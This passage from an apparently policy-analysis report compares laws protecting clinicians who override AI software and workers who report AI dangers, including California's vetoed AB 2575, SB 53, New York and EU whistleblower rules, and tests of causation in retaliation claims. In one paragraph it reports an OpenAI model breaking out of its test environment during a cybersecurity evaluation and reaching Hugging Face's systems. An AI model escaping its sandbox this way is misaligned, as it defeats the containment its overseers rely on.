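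The federal bill would also give staff some collective influence over the software. Each hospital would need a clinical AI committee that met every quarter and had at least as many non-managers as managers. The hospital would have to review the committee's findings and any reports of outputs that staff often have to override, but it would not have to change or withdraw the system.

A worker could enforce the federal job protections in two ways. She could complain to the Department of Labor, with help from a union representative even if she was not a member of the union. The department could impose a penalty of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations, and her complaint would fall under a standard of proof borrowed from aviation law that is relatively favorable to workers. Or she could sue directly in federal court, even if she had signed an agreement to settle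 disputes by private arbitration. The court could award up to three times her losses and order the hospital to reinstate her while the case was pending. Temporary reinstatement may be worth more than the money to someone who would otherwise spend a year or two out of work. The fixed damages are lower for punishing an override ($5,000 to $20,000) than for punishing a complaint ($10,000 to $100,000).

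AB 2575 relied on the Labor Commissioner to enforce it, by investigating, ordering temporary relief, issuing a citation or suing the employer. The bill did not expressly let workers sue, but it declared it "the public policy of the State of California" that they be free to use their professional judgement, and a dismissed nurse could have cited those words in a wrongful discharge claim. The state's labour department expected to spend more than $300,000 a year on staff to enforce an earlier version, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026).

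Under the Right to Override Act, the nurse on the surgical ward would probably keep her job. She judged at the time that withholding treatment was appropriate, and the hospital dismissed her because of it. Even if she had skipped the blood pressure reading, she would have a good argument, because the bill does not require her judgement to meet a professional standard. The hospital could try to show that it dismissed her for the missing reading and would have done so whatever the software recommended. The patient could still sue her, since section 303 preserves malpractice and negligence claims, and nothing in the bill would stop a licensing board from investigating.

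This seems to me too generous to a careless nurse. 

The forbidden punishments include any disciplinary action and any change that leaves the professional materially worse off, so a formal warning or a period of supervised work might also be unlawful. The hospital would have less freedom to respond to the professional's work than a court or a board, even though it knows that work better.

### What "based solely on" would have meant

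AB 2575 was at first much like the federal bill. The March version would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "because of" an override she judged appropriate (California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). On 17 April, a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a state licensing board, heard the objection that this wording might shield workers from professional accountability and place all of it on the employer.

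Ortega agreed to narrow the bill within days. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), the amended version forbade retaliation "based solely on" a worker overriding or relying on the software. Workers still had to meet the standard of care. The rule on retaliation no longer included a test of what the worker judged appropriate.

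The word "solely" makes the protection easy for an employer to avoid. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse mostly because she overrode an alert, and partly because she wrote up her notes two hours late. On a strict reading, she has no claim, because the override was not the sole reason. An employer could find some other fault to cite in most people's work records.

Legislators added more qualifications before the bill reached the governor. Under the enrolled text, workers still had to follow their employer's written policies, among other duties. They did not have to follow a policy that required them to accept the software's output or not to override it, so an employer could not use such a policy to remove the protection.

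Adam Hart's protection under AB 2575 would have depended on how his hospital worded its protocol. The protocol required staff to act on the sepsis alert, which looks like a policy of accepting the output, so his refusal would probably not have breached a duty under the bill. But a hospital could instead require fluids for every patient with suspected sepsis, without mentioning software. If a charge nurse then treated the alert as grounds for suspicion, a nurse who withheld fluids would be breaking an ordinary clinical policy, and the hospital could discipline her for that.

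The nurse on the surgical ward would have had a much weaker case under AB 2575 than under the federal bill. If she skipped the blood pressure reading, she would lose, because the hospital had a separate reason to dismiss her. If she did everything a careful nurse would do, she could win only by persuading the Labor Commissioner that the hospital's complaint about her clinical judgement was a cover for its objection to the override. A hospital that sincerely but wrongly believed she had been careless would probably also win, because that belief is still a reason other than the override.

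### Blaming a clinician for failing to override

AB 2575 also dealt with the opposite situation, in which a clinician follows software that is wrong. Suppose the software misses a case of sepsis, the nurse trusts it, the patient dies, and the family sues the developer. The developer may argue that the nurse should have spotted the signs herself and that her failure was a superseding cause, meaning a later event significant enough to relieve an earlier wrongdoer of all liability.

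The bill would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system from making this argument, including many hospitals. They could still have argued that others shared the blame. A developer, for example, could have asked a jury to find the nurse 40% at fault and itself only 60%. It could also have presented evidence that it took reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the system's limits. The bar would not have applied to malpractice suits against licensed clinicians who provide direct care, and it would not have stopped a family from suing the nurse.

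This fairly modest part of the bill addressed a real incentive. If a clinician's failure to intervene can eliminate a developer's liability, the developer benefits from having a person nominally in charge, however little time or information that person has. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that state law already prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But because the bill was vetoed, a developer can still try to put all the blame on the clinician.

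### The arguments over AB 2575 and the veto

The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill. They argued that hospitals were adopting AI quickly while state law did little to protect professional judgement, and cited an estimate that 65% of American hospitals already used such tools. Ortega added that employers were pressing staff to defer to systems that might be wrong or biased.

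The California State Assembly also described a 2023 experiment that supports some of these concerns. Clinicians used chest X-rays to diagnose why patients were ill, and were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose to 76 to 78% with a good model but fell to 62% with a systematically biased one, and explanations of the model's answers did not solve the problem. Clinicians evidently follow bad advice, but the experiment did not test whether fear of an employer leads them to do so. It is therefore better evidence for training clinicians and checking the software than for a law against retaliation.

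Hospitals, health insurers, technology companies and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed the bill. In the California Hospital Association's letter to state senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of opponents claimed that the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. The coalition warned that a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's error with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's work. It also objected to a duty to disclose details of each system to staff, but the enrolled bill no longer contained that duty.

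The warning about peer review was exaggerated. By the time of the letter, the bill had contained the word "solely" and the clause on the standard of care for almost four months. Under that wording, a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment even if she had overridden the software. The opponents did have a point about the burden on hospitals. Any nurse disciplined for a bad decision that contradicted the software could have filed a complaint, and the hospital would have had to defend its decision to a state agency even if the discipline was justified.

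Both sides described the bill as stronger than it was. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* summarises it as a ban on adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". That is accurate, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly, but it omits the worker's remaining duties. National Nurses United described a right to override unsafe outputs "without fear of retaliation", but a nurse whose paperwork was late could not safely have relied on that description.

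On 28 August the Senate voted 18 to 10 for the bill, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). It still failed, because a bill needs 21 votes there and some senators abstained or were absent. The Senate passed an amended version three days later, and the Assembly agreed to it by 51 votes to 16.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Holland & Knight's summary of his message, his two main reasons were that he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He also praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

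The objection to "solely" is sound, because employers rarely act for a single reason and an agency would have struggled to establish that nothing else played a part. But legislators had chosen the word to reassure people who feared the bill would protect bad care. If they replace it with "because of", more workers will have a realistic claim, and the Commissioner will more often have to decide whether a hospital's clinical criticism was genuine. A revised bill that met Newsom's first objection would therefore make his second one more serious.

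### Who decides whether an override was sound

The enrolled bill was meant to avoid the need for medical expertise. The Commissioner had to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, and could consider evidence of other motives without ruling on whether the worker had met the standard of care. Labour agencies routinely make such judgments. If a hospital dismisses a nurse for theft, for example, an agency can assess whether the hospital really believed she stole without having to determine her guilt.

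It is harder with an override, because the protected act and the alleged misconduct are the same decision. The Commissioner could check whether the hospital had punished other nurses for similar errors that did not involve software, whether a clinician had reviewed the case before the dismissal, and whether the hospital's explanation had changed over time. These checks would often be enough. When they were not, the outcome would depend on whether the hospital's clinical criticism was plausible, which someone without medical training would struggle to judge. The governor's objection therefore has some force, though the Commissioner could have sought expert advice in those cases.

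A licensing board has the expertise, but a nurse might not want its opinion, because her complaint about being dismissed would give an account of her possible mistake to the body that can take away her licence. A panel of fellow nurses would be less threatening, and Texas already uses one in its safe-harbour procedure for nurses who question an assignment. However, panel members who work at the same hospital depend on the same managers as she does.

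Whoever reviews an override should probably ask whether a competent professional could have made the same decision with the information available at the time. This standard would protect a nurse who examined her patient properly but was wrong, and would still let the hospital discipline one who skipped the blood pressure reading. It would also limit hindsight bias, which is strong when a patient has spent a week in intensive care.

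Outside the licensed professions, it is much harder to judge whether an override was justified. A reviewer could at least check a benefits caseworker's decision against eligibility rules. If an evaluator advised against releasing an AI model, a panel could judge whether the evaluator was honest and ran the tests properly, but without a professional standard it could hardly judge the advice itself.

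## Whistleblower laws that cover AI companies and the organisations that use AI

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people for reporting a problem rather than for overriding an AI system, so an overseer with no legal right to override may still have some protection if she tells the right person. Such a law could hardly have helped Adam Hart if he had withheld the fluids without telling anyone, but he also argued with the charge nurse, and in some places that argument could count as a report.

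These laws apply only if they cover the person reporting, the subject of the report and its recipient, so one narrow definition can leave a worker unprotected under an otherwise generous law. The laws also differ in what an employer must set up in advance and in what a worker can recover after retaliation.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers in January. There are probably more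 by now. A hospital or benefits agency that buys its AI software is not a frontier developer.

Even at a frontier developer, the new protection is only for a "covered employee", which the text on the legal reference site FindLaw defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. LawAI thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. Someone who tests whether a model helps to make biological weapons almost certainly qualifies, but someone who tests how it talks to distressed teenagers may not.

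A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, as LawAI points out. The risk must also arise because a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

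In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) asks whether an employee who had foreseen this could have safely warned the government. Under SB 53, expecting a break-in would not have protected her unless she also had reason to believe that it could do catastrophic harm.

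She could have taken her warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate it. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights. Large ones must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports an honest hunch and her manager works out who sent it and retaliates, she could have no claim under SB 53. Identifying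 her may be easy when few people have access to the information she reported.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an order against the employer while the case continues, and the order stays in force during any appeal. The judge must consider whether retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The section also provides for attorney's fees but does not mention damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts litigation over this omission, while LawAI assumes that whistleblowers can recover damages. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a large developer.

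### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee in the state, including hospital staff, who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

SB 53 made this older statute more useful by creating new duties that a developer can breach. A software engineer who is not a covered employee cannot rely on either law to report that a model is dangerous. But if a large developer publishes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, the engineer can report that under the older statute, because the false statement is illegal. The same applies if the developer fails to report a serious incident to the state within 15 days.

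From January 2027, a nurse could similarly report that her hospital was breaching AB 1979, the new law on clinicians' independent judgement. If it dismissed her, she would have a better claim if the reason was that report than if it was overriding an AI system. California's health code also protects hospital staff who complain about the quality of care, whether or not software was involved.

### New York's portal and the law behind it

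In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists the laws she could enforce, including the state's data-security statute and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act, which will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. The portal does not add any protection from dismissal.

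In New York, whistleblower protection comes mainly from section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers individual contractors as well as employees. It protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. It also protects workers who object to the dangerous activity or refuse to take part in it, so it is one of the few whistleblower laws that might cover overriding an AI system.

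However, a worker who goes straight to the portal could lose this protection. Section 740 generally requires her to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent or she reasonably believes her supervisor would destroy the evidence.

Section 740 also covers breaches of any law, so it will protect reports that a developer has breached the RAISE Act, whatever the Act provides. Illinois has had a similar general law since 2025, so workers there do not have to rely on the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, for protection.

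### The federal bill

No U.S. federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa and five co-sponsors introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect workers who report two kinds of problem.

An "AI violation" would be either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An "AI security vulnerability" would be any security lapse, legal or illegal, that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.

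The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, although supporters mostly discuss it as protection for staff at AI laboratories. For example, it would have protected NaviHealth staff who reported that the company was using its algorithm to end care that Medicare's rules covered, because that would be a suspected breach of federal law in the use of AI.

The phrase about failing to respond is the bill's main weakness. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes deleting it. The paper argues that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief on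 both points. The phrase is a bigger problem for early warnings. An evaluator who tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it is not reporting a failure to respond, because nobody has had time to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect her report, even though reporting that early gives the company its best chance to fix the problem.

Under the bill, workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress, or internally to a supervisor or someone with authority to act. The bill would not require employers to set up a reporting channel, and it would not protect disclosures to the press or refusals to follow an order. An overseer who overrode a system would therefore have to base any retaliation claim on what she told her supervisor about it.

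A successful worker would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would complain first to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. An agreement to arbitrate disputes privately would not stop her. The bill allows up to six years for a court case and, on Gitau and colleagues' reading, longer in some circumstances. But its complaint procedure comes from aviation law, which gives workers only 90 days to file. Because the complaint must come first, 90 days may be the effective deadline for many workers.

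Sayidali and colleagues also doubt that the bill's remedies clearly cover lost equity, especially when a company is private and its shares are hard to value. They suggest adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

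Congress has not passed the bill, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as still pending. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects.

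### Could federal law displace the state protections?

Another proposal in Congress could weaken SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a package of AI legislation that would block state laws on how developers build AI models. The block would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office confirmed federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, the package's main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee hearing.

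If Congress displaced SB 53's safety duties, California's workers could no longer usefully report breaches of them. Covered employees might also lose their protection for reporting catastrophic dangers, depending on whether the final wording also displaced the Labor Code provisions that protect them. The general whistleblower statutes would probably survive, because they regulate employment in every industry rather than the building of models. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so California employees could report a developer that broke the new federal rules. Employees worried about a danger that broke no rule could lose the most protection.

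The package's original draft contained its own whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Workers may end up better or worse off, depending on whether Congress enacts such protections along with the block on state law.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, managers and job applicants, as well as people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 omits family members, because in the San Francisco area both spouses often work in the AI industry.

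Article 87 currently helps staff at AI developers more than staff at hospitals, because the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply, while its duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. A nurse who reports that her hospital never trained anyone to oversee its sepsis software is therefore not yet reporting a breach of Article 26. She might still be protected if the hospital broke EU rules on data protection or product safety, which the directive covers separately.

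The directive offers three routes:

- **Internal.** Private organisations with at least 50 workers, and most public bodies, must have a confidential channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that.
- **External.** A worker may go directly to the responsible authority without telling her employer first.
- **Public.** The directive protects a disclosure to the press or the public if an authority has failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or a cover-up.

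The European Commission's AI Office launched an online tool for external reports on 24 November 2025 (Mondaq, *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*). People with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can use it anonymously, in any official EU language (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool covers deployers only if the AI Office directly supervises their systems (Latvijas Banka, *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*). A nurse or benefits caseworker would normally report to a national authority instead.

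Many of the people who know most about general-purpose models work in California, and they may have no protection if they use the tool. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which would not normally govern a job in San Francisco. Section 1102.5 protects reports of breaches of state, federal and local law, which does not include the AI Act. An engineer there should probably check whether the same facts also breach American law and, if so, report them to an American agency as well.

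The United Kingdom has no separate whistleblower law for AI, but its Employment Rights Act 1996 gives workers who report dangers that break no law better protection than California's statutes do. A worker may report that even one person's health or safety is likely to be in danger, whether or not the employer has broken the law, if she reasonably believes that the report is in the public interest. A nurse in Hart's position could therefore argue that her warning to the charge nurse was itself a protected report.

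| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | What the employer must set up | What the worker can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to act | Notice of rights; anonymous channel at large developers | Court orders and legal fees; damages uncertain |
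| California section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate | Posted notice of rights and the state hotline | Damages and legal fees |
| New York section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Posted notice of rights | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees; punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
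| EU directive with Article 87 | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channel, authorities, sometimes the public | Confidential channel, generally from 50 workers | Full compensation and interim relief, under national law |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees, agency staff and some contractors | Breaches of law; dangers to health or safety | Employer, designated regulators, others on stricter conditions | Usually nothing | Uncapped compensation for dismissal |
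| Federal bill (not in force) | Employees and paid contractors | Breaches of federal law; poorly handled dangers; security lapses | Supervisors, agencies, Congress | Nothing | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### Reporting a lawful but dangerous release

Suppose an evaluator at an AI developer in San Francisco finds that a new chatbot often encourages people with psychosis to stop taking their medication. Her managers read her results and release the chatbot anyway. She tells the state attorney general, and the company fires her.

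SB 53 would not protect an employee who reported that a chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, even if she was a covered employee and thousands of users were at risk. Bad medical advice does not count as help with a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control, and it would injure people one at a time rather than in a single incident. To protect her under section 1102.5, her lawyer would have to find an illegal act, perhaps a misleading advertisement about the chatbot's safety. In New York she would have a good claim even without an illegal act, provided she had raised the danger with her managers first. The federal bill would probably protect her too, since her managers knew of a specific danger and did nothing. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health, so she might be able to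 show a suspected breach of that duty.

OpenAI's GPT-4o testers would have struggled under all of these laws, because none of them protects a report of a vague impression.

A whistleblower law that covers dangers that break no law determines only whether a report qualifies for protection. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Even under such a broad law, she would have to link her objection to the dismissal.

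### A concern raised by a contractor

A tester may work for the developer as a freelancer, or for a separate organisation that the developer lets examine its model before release. California's statutes do not treat either kind of tester as the developer's employee, although a freelancer who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee.

The federal bill would protect the freelancer because the developer pays her. The outside tester would have less protection. Her own organisation could not punish her for reporting the developer to the government, but the developer could cut off her access to the model, because it does not pay her and so would not be her "employer" under the bill. She would also have to report to the government or to someone at her own organisation. The bill apparently would not protect her if she went to the developer's safety team, although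 that would be the natural thing to do.

Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and banning retaliation by any organisation that can influence the person's work through a written contract. The directive already comes close. It protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, and extends protection to organisations that the whistleblower works for. An evaluation group in Paris that lost its access after a report would have a reasonable argument for protection, though no EU court seems to have decided such a case.

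### A report containing trade secrets

A security engineer believes outsiders could steal her company's model weights. She writes to a Senate committee and attaches diagrams of how the company stores the weights.

The federal bill fits her report almost exactly, because she described an AI security vulnerability to Congress. No confidentiality agreement could waive her rights under the bill. But it protects only a "lawful act". Federal trade secret law gives people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to an official if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Poor security may not violate any law, so the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

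The directive allows a worker to disclose a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary to reveal a breach. This protects her if she attaches the few pages that prove her point, but probably not if she sends the company's entire archive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI shows that legal protection can depend on who receives a disclosure. The federal bill would plausibly have covered his memo to board members about security against foreign theft. It would not have covered the document he shared with outside researchers, so OpenAI could still have cited that document as its reason for dismissing him.

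Confidentiality agreements also deter some people from reporting at all. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2026 that sweeping agreements deter reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company merely for imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the Commission, and one such case led to an $18 million penalty. The federal bill would apply only after a worker had spoken up. SB 53 is stronger on this point because it forbids frontier developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

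### The employers' case for narrow coverage

Several industry groups, including the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed SB 53 as a whole or sought amendments, while Anthropic supported it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Employers have some good reasons to want whistleblower provisions in particular to stay narrow.

Security is the most serious concern. A report explaining how someone could steal a model would also help a thief, and each person who holds a copy is another target. The federal bill would let a former contractor send such a report to any member of Congress, and has no rules for how the recipient should store it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, which favours stronger protection than SB 53 offers, accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

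But this argument supports limiting who receives sensitive reports, not who may make them. Lawmakers could let every employee and outside tester report to one government office with secure systems and technical staff. That would probably create less risk of theft than letting a small safety team write to hundreds of congressional offices.

Employers can also argue that safety staff make better-informed reports, and LawAI counts this as an advantage of SB 53's narrow definition. An engineer who hears that a model failed a test may not know that colleagues have since fixed the fault. But she still needs reasonable cause for her belief, and she may see things the safety team does not, such as an instruction to delete the failed result.

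A harder problem is that safety staff often disagree about releases. If the law covers dangers that break no law, many of these disagreements could become protected reports, and a company that later dismissed someone involved for poor work or a genuine leak would have to defend its reasons. Requiring the danger to be substantial and specific would exclude vague complaints, but not a detailed warning that turned out to be wrong. Lawmakers have to accept some of this burden on companies if they want to hear the warnings that turn out to be right.

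Whistleblower laws have to give someone the power to act on reports, as well as protect the people who make them. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, so a covered employee could make a protected report of a catastrophic danger to an official who may be unable to stop it.

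## How a retaliation claim is proved and how often claims succeed

To prove retaliation, a worker must first show that her report qualifies for protection, then connect it to what her employer did to her. The employer usually holds most of the evidence about why it acted.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI developer earns $200,000 a year. A model fails her safety test, and she reports the failure to her manager in writing. Three weeks later the company dismisses her. It cites a poor review for missed deadlines, which she received four months before her report.

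### From the report to the employer's defence

If a statute covers an employee's report and she reasonably believed what it said, the report counts as protected activity. She must then show that her employer knew about it.

In a large company, the executive who approves a dismissal may not know that the employee made a report, even if the manager who recommended the dismissal does. Jurors were unsure how to handle this when Trevor Murray, a research strategist, sued the Swiss bank UBS. They asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or anyone who contributed to it, and whether a contribution could be as passive as "I'm not fighting for him", according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's reports had influenced the decision because of those reports.

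Anonymous channels make it harder to prove that the employer knew who made a report. If the evaluator reports anonymously, her manager may never find out it was her, which protects her better than any lawsuit. But if he guesses correctly and dismisses her, the company can deny that it knew.

The next element is an adverse action. Dismissal qualifies, but a lower performance rating or a move to a less interesting project might not. In retaliation cases under US civil rights law, courts ask whether the treatment might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining, and they often apply a similar test in whistleblower cases.

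The worker must also show causation, usually through circumstantial evidence, because managers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for reporting a problem. The law firm Zuckerman Law lists timing, shifting explanations and changes in the employer's practices among the usual kinds of such evidence. The three weeks between her report and her dismissal are short enough to look suspicious. Her poor review helps the company because it predates the report, so nobody can have invented it afterwards. But the company kept her on for four months after that review, and it will have to explain what changed. If five colleagues received the same rating and all still have their jobs, the review looks like a pretext. She will probably see their files only if she sues.

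Finally, the employer can defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway. The standard of proof for this defense depends on the statute.

### Four tests of causation

A sole-cause test is the hardest for workers to meet. California's vetoed AB 2575 contained one, in the words "based solely on". Under it, the evaluator would have to show that the report was the company's only reason for dismissing her. She would almost certainly lose, because she had missed deadlines and her manager had complained about it.

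Under a but-for test, an employee has to show that she would still have her job if she had not made the report. The report does not have to be the only cause. If her manager tolerated missed deadlines for months and would not have dismissed her without the report, she wins. American courts use this test for retaliation claims under the main federal law against job discrimination, and they tend to apply it to other statutes whose only wording on causation is "because of". The burden of proof stays with her throughout, so she loses if the court can't tell what would have happened without the report.

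Under a contributing-factor test, the evaluator has to show that her report played some part in her dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her without the report. This means the company must show that its claim is highly probable, not just more likely than not, which is the standard in most civil cases. Both SB 53 and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code use this test.

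The burden of proof can change the outcome. Courts don't put numbers on their doubts, but suppose the judge is sure that the report played a part and thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She loses under the but-for test, because the report probably made no difference to the outcome, but wins under the contributing-factor test, because the company must show that it is highly probable it would have dismissed her anyway, and 60% is well short of that.

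The EU's Whistleblower Directive shifts the burden of proof to the employer almost from the start. Once the evaluator establishes that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". She needs no evidence about timing or motive. According to the directive's preamble, the employer should have to show that its action was not linked in any way to the report. However, the directive does not require clear and convincing evidence, so a national court may accept the employer's explanation on the ordinary standard of proof.

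| Test | The report played a part, but the company clearly would have dismissed her anyway | The company would have kept her if she had not reported, though the deadlines also counted | The court cannot tell whether the report played any part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely because of | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| But-for | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Contributing factor | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| EU reversed burden | Depends on the national court | Wins | Wins |

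The last column shows a limit of the contributing-factor test. The test helps a worker a great deal, but only after she has found some evidence of a link.

### The aviation procedure

Congress wrote the contributing-factor test into an aviation whistleblower law (49 U.S.C. § 42121) in 2000 and has since used the same test in laws covering finance, railways and other industries. The aviation law also assigns complaints to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates them.

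The *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, as published by OSHA, gives a worker 90 days to file a retaliation complaint. The Department of Labor must dismiss the complaint without investigating unless she makes an initial case that her report contributed to the employer's action. The employer can also stop an investigation at the outset with clear and convincing evidence for its defence.

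If the complaint is not dismissed, the department has 60 days to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe it. If there is, it issues a preliminary order that can include reinstatement. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. The final order is due within 120 days after the hearing, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court. The deadlines total 210 days, not counting the hearing. A worker who complains frivolously or in bad faith can be ordered to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

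An objection does not suspend the preliminary order to reinstate the worker. In principle, the evaluator could be back at work within about two months, while the company was still contesting her claim. Mine-safety law provides even stronger protection of this kind. In practice, employers have sometimes refused to comply, and in 2006 a federal appeals court declined to enforce a preliminary reinstatement order in a case under the finance statute, which uses the same procedure.

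A judge can consider the employer's explanation at both stages of these proceedings. In *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway*, the Labor Department's appeals body, the Administrative Review Board, decided that a judge may weigh the employer's evidence when asking whether the report contributed at all. The company does not have to meet the higher standard at that first stage, so the evaluator's missed deadlines could defeat her claim before the company had to prove anything.

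Both federal bills on AI use the aviation burdens of proof, but perhaps only for part of the process. The Right to Override Act, the U.S. Congress bill for health workers, applies them to complaints to the Labor Department, while its separate provision on lawsuits does not mention them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the U.S. Senate bill, has a similar gap for cases that move to court after 180 days. By contrast, the finance statute clearly applies the aviation burdens to court actions too. A judge might well apply them in court under the AI bills, but could instead read the words "because of" as a but-for test. A nurse who sued for the larger damages available in court could then face a harder test than if she had stayed with the department. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to each bill that applies the aviation burdens in court.

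### How much a report must contribute

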